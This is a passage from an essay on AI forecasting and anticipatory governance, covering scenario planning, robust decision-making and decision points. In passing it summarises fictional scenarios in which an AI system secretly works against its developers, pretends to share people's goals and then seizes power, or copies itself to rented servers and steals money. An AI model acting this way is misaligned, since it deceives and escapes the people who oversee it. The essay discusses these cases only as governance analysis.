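Forecasters have done better at predicting what AI can do than how people and governments will react to it. Nardo finds this pattern in both of Kokotajlo's stories. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Three were on track, one was wrong, and four were still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade away, fits the same pattern and mattered to the essay's argument about competition between states. Because half of the predictions are ungraded, the essay adds little to the overall record.

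Whether a political prediction came true often depends on how generously it is graded. In *AI 2027*, the US military gradually gives the leading AI company more contracts, and in 2027 the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 the defense secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the military's terms, and a federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch sees a close parallel because in both cases officials treated concern for safety as disloyalty. A stricter grader could say that the government and its favourite company grow closer in the story, but the opposite happened. Both readings are reasonable because nobody specified in advance what would count as the prediction coming true.

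Forecasters have been right about some social questions. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and it has had none. They were predicting that little would change, which is usually right over a year or two. The failures were mostly predictions of dramatic change, such as a flood of propaganda or a Chinese national AI project. Hardly any forecasts in the record correctly predicted when a large social change caused by AI would happen and what form it would take, partly because few such changes have happened yet.

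The five scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science published in 2023 show the same contrast, though the office did not offer them as forecasts. In the least ambitious, "AI Disappoints", the best AI systems are only just moving beyond chatbots and image generators, businesses struggle to use them, and investors are looking elsewhere. By February 2026, one coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. In another scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents appear in the late 2020s that can plan, set themselves smaller goals and learn to use other software. Agents that could do much of this were already widely used by 2026.

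METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete grew about 180-fold between March 2024 and February 2026. The least ambitious of the office's scenarios had become impossible more than three years before the date it described, and developers had already built some of what was in the more ambitious ones.

The social parts of the 2023 scenarios have become outdated more slowly than the parts about what AI can do. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", automation takes enough jobs in some industries by 2030 to cause a public backlash. By late 2026 this had not happened on a national scale, but it was no less plausible. An official using the 2023 scenarios would have needed new ones within three years to plan for AI's capabilities, but could have kept most of the work on unemployment.

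The short-term record is also of little use for judging the longest-range claims. The institute that ran the 2022 tournament found no link between how accurate participants had been by 2025 and how likely they thought AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100. A minister therefore cannot settle the dispute about catastrophe by listening to whichever side has the better score so far.

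## What anticipatory governance needs from foresight

The mixed record of AI forecasts matters less if scenarios can be useful without being accurate. Most people who write exploratory scenarios think this is possible, because they aim to inform anticipatory governance. Researchers developed the theory of anticipatory governance in the 2000s for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

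### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could have planned its streets to limit the number of cars, but hardly anyone foresaw smog and traffic jams. By 1970 both problems were obvious, but millions of people lived in suburbs that they could leave only by car.

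With a freely downloadable AI model, the dilemma can unfold in days. Before release, the developer can still withhold the model but doesn't know everything people will do with it. By the time misuse is visible, nobody can recall the copies.

Better prediction would ease the dilemma by revealing the effects earlier. Collingridge doubted that this would work and advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply correct later. Anticipatory governance offers another remedy by making people and institutions quicker to notice and respond to problems. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), by the philosopher Sergio Urueña, claims only that anticipation is a tool for addressing the dilemma, not that it solves it.

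### Guston's three capacities

David Guston, a political scientist, directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines anticipatory governance as a capacity that extends throughout society, not only government. He sees many options between letting a technology develop freely and banning it, such as licences, liability rules, technical standards, treaties, public protest and the choices that scientists make in their laboratories. He also insists that "anticipate" does not mean "predict". "Anticipate" comes from Latin words for taking hold of something beforehand, and he connects it with ability.

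Guston divides this capacity into foresight, public engagement and integration. Foresight means describing several plausible futures for people to discuss. Staff at his centre used the scientific literature to write short scenes about future nanotechnologies, and researchers in the field checked them for technical mistakes. Public engagement means that scientists and citizens exchange information and learn about each other's values. In spring 2008 the centre ran a forum at six places across the United States, where citizens discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Integration means bringing social questions into technical work while it is under way. One project trained ten doctoral students for 20 studies inside laboratories, and Guston reports that some of the scientists they worked with changed how they did their research.

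Guston argues that foresight, engagement and integration must work together. Citizens need descriptions of possible futures before they can discuss them, and scientists can't take public values into account without hearing what they are.

The centre held a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was developing a tabletop device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared. The device raised questions that chemistry can't answer, including what a doctor should tell a healthy person with a worrying result. After the workshop, the scientists changed the focus of their research. Anticipatory governance aims for this kind of change, made while the scientists could still redesign the device cheaply. But Guston, who was describing his own centre's work, does not say what they changed or whether they might have changed it anyway.

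The citizens' forum had less effect on decisions. Guston considers it proof that the United States could hold a good national public discussion, but he asks who would run one meant to directly influence policy.

### Readiness without prediction

Guston rejects prediction as a basis for governing new technology. The case for doing without it can be set out like this:

1. Nobody can reliably predict how an emerging technology will develop.
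2. People who think through several plausible futures get better at noticing change and responding to it.
3. This readiness helps whichever future comes.
4. Therefore, foresight can improve governance without predicting anything.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann accepts that readiness is valuable and differs from prediction. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he recalls a report about physics students who had to drop a ball onto a marked spot while running across a basketball court. They knew about inertia, but many released the ball directly above the spot, so it landed too far ahead. Basketball players can hit the spot without knowing the theory.

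But Nordmann denies that imagining the future is a good way to prepare for it. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers for a child running into the road. They know such things can happen because similar things have happened before, so they use knowledge of the present world. A technology that transforms society would create a different world, and Nordmann thinks nobody can know enough about that world to rehearse for it.

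He also thinks that trying to do so is harmful, partly because talk about a possible future makes it seem real. In his earlier essay *If and Then* (2007), he criticised sentences that begin with a possibility and end with a demand for action. One of his examples is roughly that if it becomes possible to connect brains directly to machines, then people's privacy is in danger, because machines will read their minds. The sentence begins with an "if" but ends as though the technology were certain to arrive. Warnings about AI often have the same form, such as "If AI can do all AI research by 2028, governments need an emergency plan now."

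Stating probabilities is one defence against this mistake. Someone who gives the first event a 10% chance, and the harm a 20% chance if that event happens, is describing a 2% risk, and a minister can decide whether 2% deserves her attention. A scenario without probabilities doesn't help her decide, so on this point declining to predict makes Nordmann's problem worse.

Nordmann also complains that people who concentrate on the future overlook the present. Energy policymakers expected change to come from scientific breakthroughs, so fracking, which was not new, surprised them. Similarly, a ministry that spends its time on superintelligence may neglect the faulty software that already helps decide who receives benefits.

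This complaint is fair as a warning about priorities, but one of Nordmann's own examples shows the danger of waiting too long. He dismissed mind-reading machines as not even "in-the-making". In 2023, about a decade later, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans and a language model to reconstruct the gist of stories people were listening to. The next year Colorado passed a law to protect data about brain activity. The law was still ahead of the danger, because the Texas system worked only for volunteers who cooperated and had spent about 16 hours in a scanner, but a legislator who had waited for mind-reading to become part of the known world would have started late.

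Nordmann also objects that scenarios encourage the illusion that people can control history, and that people who have grown up with a technology will judge it by different values. Many people in 1980 would have been horrified by a device that constantly reported its owner's location, but most people now carry one. He suggests treating scenarios as proposals and asking whether anyone would want to live in them, rather than whether they will happen. This suits a prescriptive scenario such as *AI 2040*, but is less useful to an official preparing for disasters, which nobody wants.

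### Urueña's reply

In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) replies that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. He distinguishes four ways of using a future. The predictive and exploratory approaches correspond to the scenario types of the same names, and the strategic approach is close to backcasting. The critical approach examines who produced the futures that people already talk about, what assumptions they rest on and who gains from them.

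According to Urueña, Nordmann's objections apply mainly to the predictive approach, which supporters of anticipatory governance also reject. Nordmann recommends something close to the critical approach, though he doesn't call it anticipation.

Urueña accepts that any exercise takes some assumptions for granted and so treats part of an imagined future as real. He also accepts that strategic and exploratory exercises can distract people from the present. His remedy is to start with the critical approach and keep questioning the assumptions. For an AI scenario, participants might ask why every story includes a race with China, or whether its authors work for a company that benefits if investors believe in rapid progress.

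The reply rebuts the claim that all anticipation is disguised prediction, but it is weaker as a defence of the exercises people actually run. Urueña reviewed 17 of them in *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* and found that most explored a technology's possible impacts, while only five explicitly questioned its purpose. Even some of those five assumed that the technology should go ahead. He concludes that researchers cannot settle the value of anticipation by theory alone and have to look at how each exercise works in practice.

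### Readiness for what?

A different objection concerns the third premise, that readiness helps whichever future comes. Readiness is always readiness for something, and nobody can rehearse everything.

The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in its first report, published in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national plan, written in 2011, was for influenza and was based on the assumption that trying to stop a new virus from spreading would waste resources. In 2016 officials held a large exercise about a flu pandemic and a smaller one about a coronavirus, but the 2011 plan was still in place when Covid-19 arrived. Rehearsing for flu helped with some things, such as planning for a shortage of hospital beds, but it did not prepare the country to trace millions of contacts.

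Choosing what to rehearse involves a judgement of likelihood, even if nobody states it. Suppose a department has time for only one exercise. Rehearsing mass unemployment would save £100 million if it happened, and rehearsing an AI-assisted cyberattack would save £300 million if that happened. Choosing the unemployment exercise makes sense only if mass unemployment is more than three times as likely as the attack. An official who chooses it has made a forecast, though perhaps a very rough one, even if she says she hasn't.

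Supporters of anticipatory governance can answer that some kinds of readiness are general. Officials who have worked through any crisis together know whom to call, who has the authority to decide and how to hire experts quickly. This is true, but it does little to justify detailed AI scenarios, because a flood exercise could teach the same things. Scenarios about AI are worth the extra effort only if they teach something specific to AI, and the more specific the lesson, the more its value depends on whether that kind of future is likely. (Measures that work in many different futures depend on it less.)

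To use foresight for governance, people need to know enough about what is likely that they can choose a few futures worth rehearsing, but they do not need a best guess about what will happen or when.

### What practitioners do with futures

In *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, Karlijn Muiderman (2022) studied whether foresight practitioners keep prediction out of their work. She used a workshop, interviews and a survey to ask 24 people from 19 projects on the future of food how they thought about the future in their projects and what kind of action they hoped for. They could give more than one answer to each question. Muiderman sorted the answers into four approaches she had found in earlier research.

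| How the project sees the future | Mentions | Action that fits this view | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some futures are more probable than others | 7 | Strategic planning to reduce risk | 16 |
| Several futures are plausible | 21 | Building the capacity to cope with uncertainty | 14 |
| Different groups want different futures | 10 | Bringing people together to create new futures | 4 |
| Claims about the future are a form of power | 2 | Questioning the assumptions behind those claims | 4 |

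Most projects combined several views. The typical one explored plausible futures, as Guston recommends, but then gave policymakers planning advice suited to probable ones. Participants explained that policymakers like numbers and likelihoods. One described beginning workshops with many different views but having to "sweep pluralism under the carpet" to produce a single story for a computer model.

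These projects already belonged to a foresight network, whose organisers chose the participants, and the participants classified their own work. But Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in climate policy exercises in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. For *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?*, they examined 12 exercises in detail and interviewed 41 people who had designed them, run them or used the results. Many of the exercises began with an open discussion of uncertainty but ended in conventional, technical plans. Central America was a partial exception, particularly where governments had set themselves ambitious goals.

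Muiderman sees a contradiction here, because conventional planning assumes that the future is fairly predictable. She may be a little too strict. A government that discusses five futures still has to adopt one budget, so some narrowing is unavoidable. Building a flood barrier can also be sensible even if nobody knows when a flood will come. Her findings are stronger evidence against the idea that a disclaimer keeps an exercise free of prediction. Officials who want likelihoods will probably add their own when they write the plan, as Schneider warned about climate scenarios.

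### Do scenarios change people's judgement?

The claim that foresight informs governance is causal, so evidence can count for or against it. Managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios before a major acquisition in 2001. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, the one about a deregulated global market convinced them to invest in shops. Stories like this are common, but people tend to remember the successes, and nobody knows what the managers would have done without the scenarios.

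Experiments are a better way to answer this, but researchers have run surprisingly few. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning. Yet when Phadnis and colleagues (2015) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning influenced managers' judgement, they found only three, all with students as subjects.

Two of Paul Schoemaker's experiments (1993) were about overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range is usually too narrow. Schoemaker found that scenarios could widen it. He suggested that they offset overconfidence with a second error, people's tendency to find a detailed story likelier than they should. This can help someone who is too sure of a single future, but the two errors may not be the same size. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek reached the opposite conclusion about confidence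 in a separate experiment in 1996.

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. These results are encouraging, but the students were not running real companies, so nobody could see how their decisions would have turned out.

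Phadnis and colleagues had experienced professionals judge long-term investments in freight transport before and after using scenarios. The scenarios had no consistent effect on the participants' confidence, but did affect their choices. Participants favoured an investment more after considering a scenario in which it was useful, and less if it wasn't. Those who considered several scenarios tended to move towards more flexible options. MIT Sloan Management Review describes many of the changes as dramatic.

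This experiment is the best evidence here that scenarios influence decisions. But if people's choices follow the scenario they are given, a team that picks unlikely scenarios can make decisions worse. The experiment showed that experts changed their minds, but it could not show that they were right to. Flexibility also costs money, and a port that buys extra land in case trade grows has wasted that money if trade never does.

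The study tested only a single use of scenarios, and *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* acknowledges that continual practice might have other effects. None of these experiments tested the claim that readiness helps whichever future comes. To test it, researchers could randomly assign officials to a scenario exercise or an ordinary briefing, and some months later give both groups a crisis that neither had rehearsed.

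### Do prepared organisations do better?

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) assessed about 80 large European companies in 2008. They compared how much foresight each company needed, given how complex and changeable its business was, with how well developed its foresight work was, and counted it as prepared if the two matched. By 2015, the prepared companies were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more.

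The study measured companies' preparedness seven years before their results, so success in 2015 cannot have paid for the foresight. But good management could still explain both the foresight and the profits. Suppose half of all companies are well managed and make a profit of 15%, while the others make 5%, so the average is 10%. Suppose also that foresight has no effect, but 80% of well-managed companies do it properly and only 20% of the others do. Then 80% of the companies with good foresight would be well managed, and the group's average profit would be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13%, which is 30% above the overall average. The study is therefore compatible with foresight having a large benefit or none. Profits are also a poor guide to whether foresight would help a government regulate AI better.

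*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game about AI in which players act as governments and AI companies, decide what to research and react to one another. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between the players were often destabilising. Players frequently reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. The security of AI companies' computers mattered a lot, because rivals could steal technology they could not build. The team believe the game helps participants understand how complicated AI governance is.

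Their evidence is mainly what the people running the games observed. They had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants later made different decisions at work. The recurring patterns also depend partly on how the game is set up, as with Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises, so the lessons are most useful as a list of problems to look into, such as how an agreement might break down.

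### Have AI scenarios changed any government decision?

The UK government's use of its scenarios is documented. The Government Office for Science outlined the first set in a discussion paper in October 2023, as background for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week. In a speech the week the paper came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak mentioned the government's newly published analysis of AI risks and announced an AI Safety Institute.

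No decision can yet be publicly traced to either set of scenarios. The main decisions came before the first set, even though its timing suggests influence. Sunak had announced the summit in June, and the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had created in the spring. The scenarios may have affected what people discussed at Bletchley Park, but they can hardly have caused the summit. The office wants every department to plan with its 2026 set, but that set has been out for only six months.

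The political readership of *AI 2027* is better documented than most. In May 2025, a month after it came out, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

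The scenario is not to blame for that plan, because Vance had already argued against heavy regulation of AI in a speech in Paris in February 2025, before the story appeared. His answer does show that a reader can understand the danger and still think first about the race. By July 2026, Axios was describing the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. *AI 2027* may have contributed, but AI systems had also become far more capable in the meantime, and Axios names no decision that followed from Vance's reading of it.

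The lack of a traceable decision is weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect. Officials rarely publish the reasons they discuss in private, and a scenario may change what a minister notices years later, the kind of influence Wack hoped for at Shell. But a benefit that leaves no trace is as hard to test as a forecast without a resolution criterion. Departments that use the 2026 scenarios could at least find out whether an exercise changed their plans by writing down those plans before and after it, as the freight planners did.

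## Whether scenarios can identify decision points without forecasting

Scenario teams often say their scenarios show governments where choices matter, even if nobody knows which scenario will come true. Özcan and colleagues, for example, say their analysis of five AI scenarios identifies key decision points for policymakers.

A decision point needs an actor, such as a government or a company, with a choice it can make. The choice must lapse or become much harder to carry out after a certain time, and the outcome must depend on what the actor chooses. For example, a town council is at a decision point if it can reserve land for a railway before builders cover the land with houses. A volcanic eruption also changes which futures remain possible, but it isn't a decision point because nobody chooses it.

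### Forks and choices

Each of the five scenarios splits into two endings, but most of the splits are not decisions.

| Scenario | What separates the two endings | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether a huge training run produces a reliable AI agent | Nobody |
| Big AI | Whether three dominant companies threaten to withdraw their services to defeat regulation | The companies |
| Diplomacy | Whether researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems | Mostly nobody |
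| Arms Race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | China's president |
| Take-off | Whether AI systems share people's goals or only appear to | Nobody, by that stage |

Only two of the splits depend mainly on a choice, and neither choice belongs to a European policymaker. A split that nobody controls can still help an official by showing what to prepare for. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, the training run succeeds, and four months later a rival company has to decide whether to let anyone download a similar model, which it then releases with new safeguards. European governments decide not to restrict such models because their public services rely on them, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken the safeguards. The release is a real decision point because the company cannot undo it.

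In the Take-off scenario, the most important choice comes long before the story splits into two endings. In late 2027, a few researchers at the leading company suspect that its AI systems are only pretending to share its goals. Their managers dismiss the concern, and the government ignores a rival company's call to slow down. In one ending the AI systems seize power in 2032, and in the other people live in safety and abundance. But the managers ignore the warning in both endings, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened if the managers had listened.

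Claims about whether a choice will be available, and for how long, are also claims about the future. In its summary of lessons from the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations suggests that meaningful international cooperation might become feasible only after a serious incident. In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI system copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, and governments soon hold an emergency summit. If the think tank is right, a strong treaty would not be available until something like this happens. It also says that time to shape the outcome is rapidly running out. Both claims are forecasts, although the scenarios are not meant to predict a single outcome. The think tank seems to recognise the need for forecasts, because it advises governments to combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

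### The vote in *AI 2027*

The split in *AI 2027* looks much more like a decision. In October 2027, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain have evidence that their best AI system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. The vote is 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two changed votes determine whether humanity survives.

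The committee has a clear choice and a deadline only if several forecasts are right. The AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, in which case the committee would have no evidence to vote on. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, but that deadline depends on Agent-4 making AI research about 50 times faster. If it made research only twice as fast, the same progress would take 25 times as long, and the committee would have about four years instead of two months.

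The vote also matters only because other things go well afterwards. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts, and the president transfers rival companies' computing power to it, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 its researchers have trained a system they can trust. Without this help, a committee that voted to slow down might have lost control anyway, or let a Chinese company two months behind take the lead.

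The team endorse slowing down over racing, but not many of the other choices in either ending. They also admit that from this point on they are guessing at the strategy of AI systems more capable than people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Someone who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner, so the claim that people would lose control is more credible than the account of how.

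### The choices in *AI 2040*

The central choice in *AI 2040* is whether the American president offers China a joint system for regulating AI. The AI Futures Project forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if the two governments do not act, and in 2040 if they follow the plan.

Astral Codex Ten says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. A government that wanted to start inspections at the beginning of 2030 might therefore have to begin work at the beginning of 2028, possibly before most politicians believed there was a crisis. Whether to fund this technology is also a decision point, and funding it is a much smaller commitment than a treaty and keeps a treaty possible.

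The plan could also fail by moving too slowly. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. If the AI agreement collapsed before researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe, the race would start again. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a university's computers, which inspectors could hardly monitor. In the scenario, the two countries therefore develop AI as fast as they safely can, pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use those systems to work on safety.

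Someone who expects AI to improve slowly would not see a decision point here. Alexander accepts this, writing that if AI is only on course to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of the plan matters. The choice may also not be politically feasible. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it with Lawfare.

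### What a decision point assumes about the future

Anyone who says that a choice changes the outcome is making two conditional forecasts, one for each option. If the outcome is some harm, they are claiming that its probability depends on whether the actor acts.

Identifying a decision point requires less knowledge than predicting what will happen. A driver can know that a seat belt makes her less likely to die in a crash without knowing whether she will crash, or exactly how dangerous the crash would be. Similarly, an official can have good reason to think that inspecting data centres makes a secret AI project less likely to succeed, without knowing whether anyone will start one. So a scenario can help identify a decision point even if nobody can say how likely the scenario is.

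A scenario can't identify a decision point without some forecasting. An official needs to know roughly how much difference the choice makes. A choice that cuts a risk from 40% to 10% deserves a president's attention, but one that cuts it from 40% to 39% may not. The official also needs to know when the choice must be made. That deadline is sometimes known, as when a law expires on a fixed date, but the deadlines in AI scenarios mostly depend on how fast AI improves, which has to be forecast.

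The story is weak evidence for these forecasts because its writer decides what each choice leads to. Evidence from outside the story, such as laboratory tests of AI systems or the history of arms control, is better.

### Finding where a policy breaks

Planners can also start from a policy and look for futures in which it fails. This is the idea behind stress-testing, which the UK's Government Office for Science recommends as a use for its AI scenarios.

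*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) applies the idea to five universities in Western Australia. The researchers collected 133 public documents and wrote 15 scenarios in which AI becomes steadily more independent. They checked each university's documents against each scenario, which gave 75 cases. A university passed only if its documents led to an accountable response, with authority, procedures, safeguards and reviews all connected, so strength in one area could not make up for a gap in another.

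The universities passed in 16 of the 25 cases in which AI helped people with their work. They passed in only four cases in which people delegated work to AI, and in none in which AI replaced people and acted on its own. The researchers could find this breaking point without estimating how likely any scenario was. But a university with time to fix only a few of the gaps would want to know which kind of AI it was likely to face first. The researchers also tested only documents, so they don't know how well the universities would cope in practice.

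### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a more mathematical kind of stress-testing, which Robert Lempert and Steven Popper began developing at RAND in the early 1990s. Analysts usually predict the future as well as they can and then recommend the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) accept in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this works when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Under deep uncertainty, however, people may argue endlessly about the predictions, or choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. Robust decision-making reverses the order:

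1. The people responsible for a decision list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how well each policy does.
3. They use statistics to find the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. They compare the policies, look for ways to fix the weaknesses, and test the improved versions.

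Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, suggests using the word "scenario" for the conditions that expose a policy's weaknesses. In robust decision-making, the scenarios come from testing the policy, whereas AI teams usually write their scenarios first and leave officials to test policies against them.

RAND used the method to help a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but did not consider climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry out the plan. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 cases.

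The water agency's plan generally failed when three things happened together: precipitation declined by at least 10%, the share of it reaching groundwater declined by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Any one of these alone did little harm. The agency could therefore concentrate on this combination without predicting every detail of the climate.

The analysts then tested a version of the plan in which the agency compared expected supply and demand every five years and took further measures if the gap passed a set limit. This version failed in only about 30 cases, although it began with the same investments. The agency also chose to add more recycling and underground storage, which reduced the failures to 25.

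The number of failures depends on the range of assumptions analysts chose, so a plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases does not have a 60% chance of failing. A range with more wet futures would have produced fewer failures. Ranking plans by failures gives every case the same weight, much as some researchers did with the IPCC's 40 emissions scenarios. Still, a fall from 120 failures to 25 is so large that the agency could probably have weighted the cases quite differently and reached the same decision.

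### Signposts and fallback plans

The regular reviews made most of the difference to the water plan. According to *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making*, a robust plan generally combines actions to take now, signposts to watch, and actions to take later if the signposts appear. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies lack much of this. The policies control what each company releases, but they do not include signposts from outside the company or commit anyone in advance to a particular response.

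Agreeing on a response in advance matters because people can disagree about the same warning. The committee in *AI 2027* receives the same evidence in both endings. If the company had promised to stop using any system that set off certain alarms, the committee might not have needed to vote, though managers could still have broken the promise.

A signpost must also appear early enough for a government to act on it. If training inspectors takes 18 months, a signpost that appears 12 months before they must start work is too late. Water agencies can review their plans every five years because droughts and populations change slowly. AI changes much faster, so an AI ministry would need to review its plans far more often.

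Some futures may give no usable warning. A government that waits for a serious incident might do well in the Diplomacy scenario, where the theft of $140,000 alerts everyone. But in the worse ending of the Take-off scenario, most safety researchers think they have solved the problem until drones kill dozens of leaders in one day. A plan to wait for signposts therefore depends on a forecast that they will appear in time.

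### An example with two futures

Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare now for rapid AI progress or wait. The table gives its losses in each future, including the cost of preparing, in billions of pounds.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

If p is the chance of fast progress, preparing has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) + 40p, or 10 + 30p, and waiting has an expected loss of 100p. Preparing has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. The government can therefore decide without a precise forecast, since an official who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 80% should both vote to prepare.

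The government could also compare the options without probabilities by their regret, which is the loss from a choice in a given future compared with the best choice for that future. If progress is slow, preparing has a regret of 10 and waiting has none. If progress is fast, preparing has no regret and waiting has a regret of 100 − 40 = 60. The largest regret is 10 for preparing and 60 for waiting, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret should prepare.

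This rule gives the same answer however unlikely fast progress is. At a 5% chance, preparing has an expected loss of 11.5 and waiting only 5, but a government using the rule would still prepare. Under the rule, any future on the list counts as worth guarding against, so the government should be careful about what it puts on the list.

A signpost would give the government another option. Suppose the government can watch for signs of fast progress at a cost of 1 and start preparing when they appear. Its total loss is 61 if progress is fast, because preparing late is less effective, and 1 if progress is slow. If the signs are completely reliable, this option has the lowest expected loss when the chance of fast progress is between 2.5% and 30%. Above 30%, the government should prepare immediately, and below 2.5%, it should neither watch nor prepare. A good signpost widens the range of forecasts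 for which delaying makes sense.

### How a third future reverses the choice

Now suppose someone adds a future in which the preparations backfire because the government signs long contracts with one AI company, whose technology soon becomes obsolete. Preparing costs 90 in this future, and waiting costs nothing.

| Regret | Slow progress | Fast progress | Obsolete technology | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
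| Prepare now | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Waiting now has the smaller maximum regret of the two options. Nobody has learned anything new about AI, and the result would be the same if the third future had a one in a million chance. If losses were weighted by probability, a very unlikely future would hardly matter. With a 70% chance of slow progress, 29% of fast progress and 1% of obsolete technology, preparing would have an expected loss of about 19.5 and waiting 29. With fast progress still at 29%, waiting would become the better choice only if the chance of the third future exceeded about 13%.

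Choosing which futures to include therefore takes the place of assigning probabilities. A team that leaves out the third future because it seems unrealistic has in effect given it no weight, even though including it would have determined the conclusion. Officials who receive only the finished list may not notice that the team made this judgement.

The decision also depends on which rule the government uses. A government minimising its largest loss, rather than its largest regret, would still prepare, because its largest loss would be 90 if it prepared and 100 if it waited.

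### When no forecast of the future is needed

Few large policies are the best option in every future. When one is, a government seems to need no probabilities to choose it, just as replacing a password that hackers have published is sensible whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. But a ministry with a limited budget still has to set priorities among such policies.

Even an option that is best in every future can be the wrong choice if it changes which future happens. Suppose the United States is deciding whether to race China to build dangerous AI, and its losses are as follows.

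| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The United States races | 60 | 10 |
| The United States holds back | 70 | 20 |

Whatever China does, the United States' loss is 10 lower if it races than if it holds back. But suppose China has a 90% chance of racing if the United States races and a 20% chance if it holds back. Racing then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55, and holding back has one of 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30. An adviser would have to forecast China's response to each policy to discover that holding back is better, because testing the policies against a fixed list of futures would favor racing. Planners can safely ignore such forecasts only when their choice has little effect on which future occurs, as when a small town prepares for climate change.

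### How robust-decision theorists reply

Supporters of robust decision-making can accept most of this, because they claim less than the phrase "without predictions" suggests. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method uses computers to make better decisions, not better predictions. But Lempert and Popper also describe it as a way to decide using "a large number of highly imperfect forecasts". Each run of the model shows what would follow from a policy under certain assumptions, so the method still relies on claims about the future, but on many conditional ones rather than one best guess.

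They would also say that probabilities can come at the end of the analysis. Analysts first work out what someone would have to believe to prefer one policy to another, and then ask whether that belief is reasonable. In the example with two futures, officials could discuss only whether the chance of fast progress is above 1/7, rather than argue about its exact value.

Lempert and colleagues describe a case in which this helped. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the programme, and wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

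The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that almost any other assumption about compensation reversed this conclusion. Members of Congress had to judge whether it would really pay nothing after a huge attack, but nobody had to predict exactly how much it would pay. Congress renewed the programme. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed the programme anyway.

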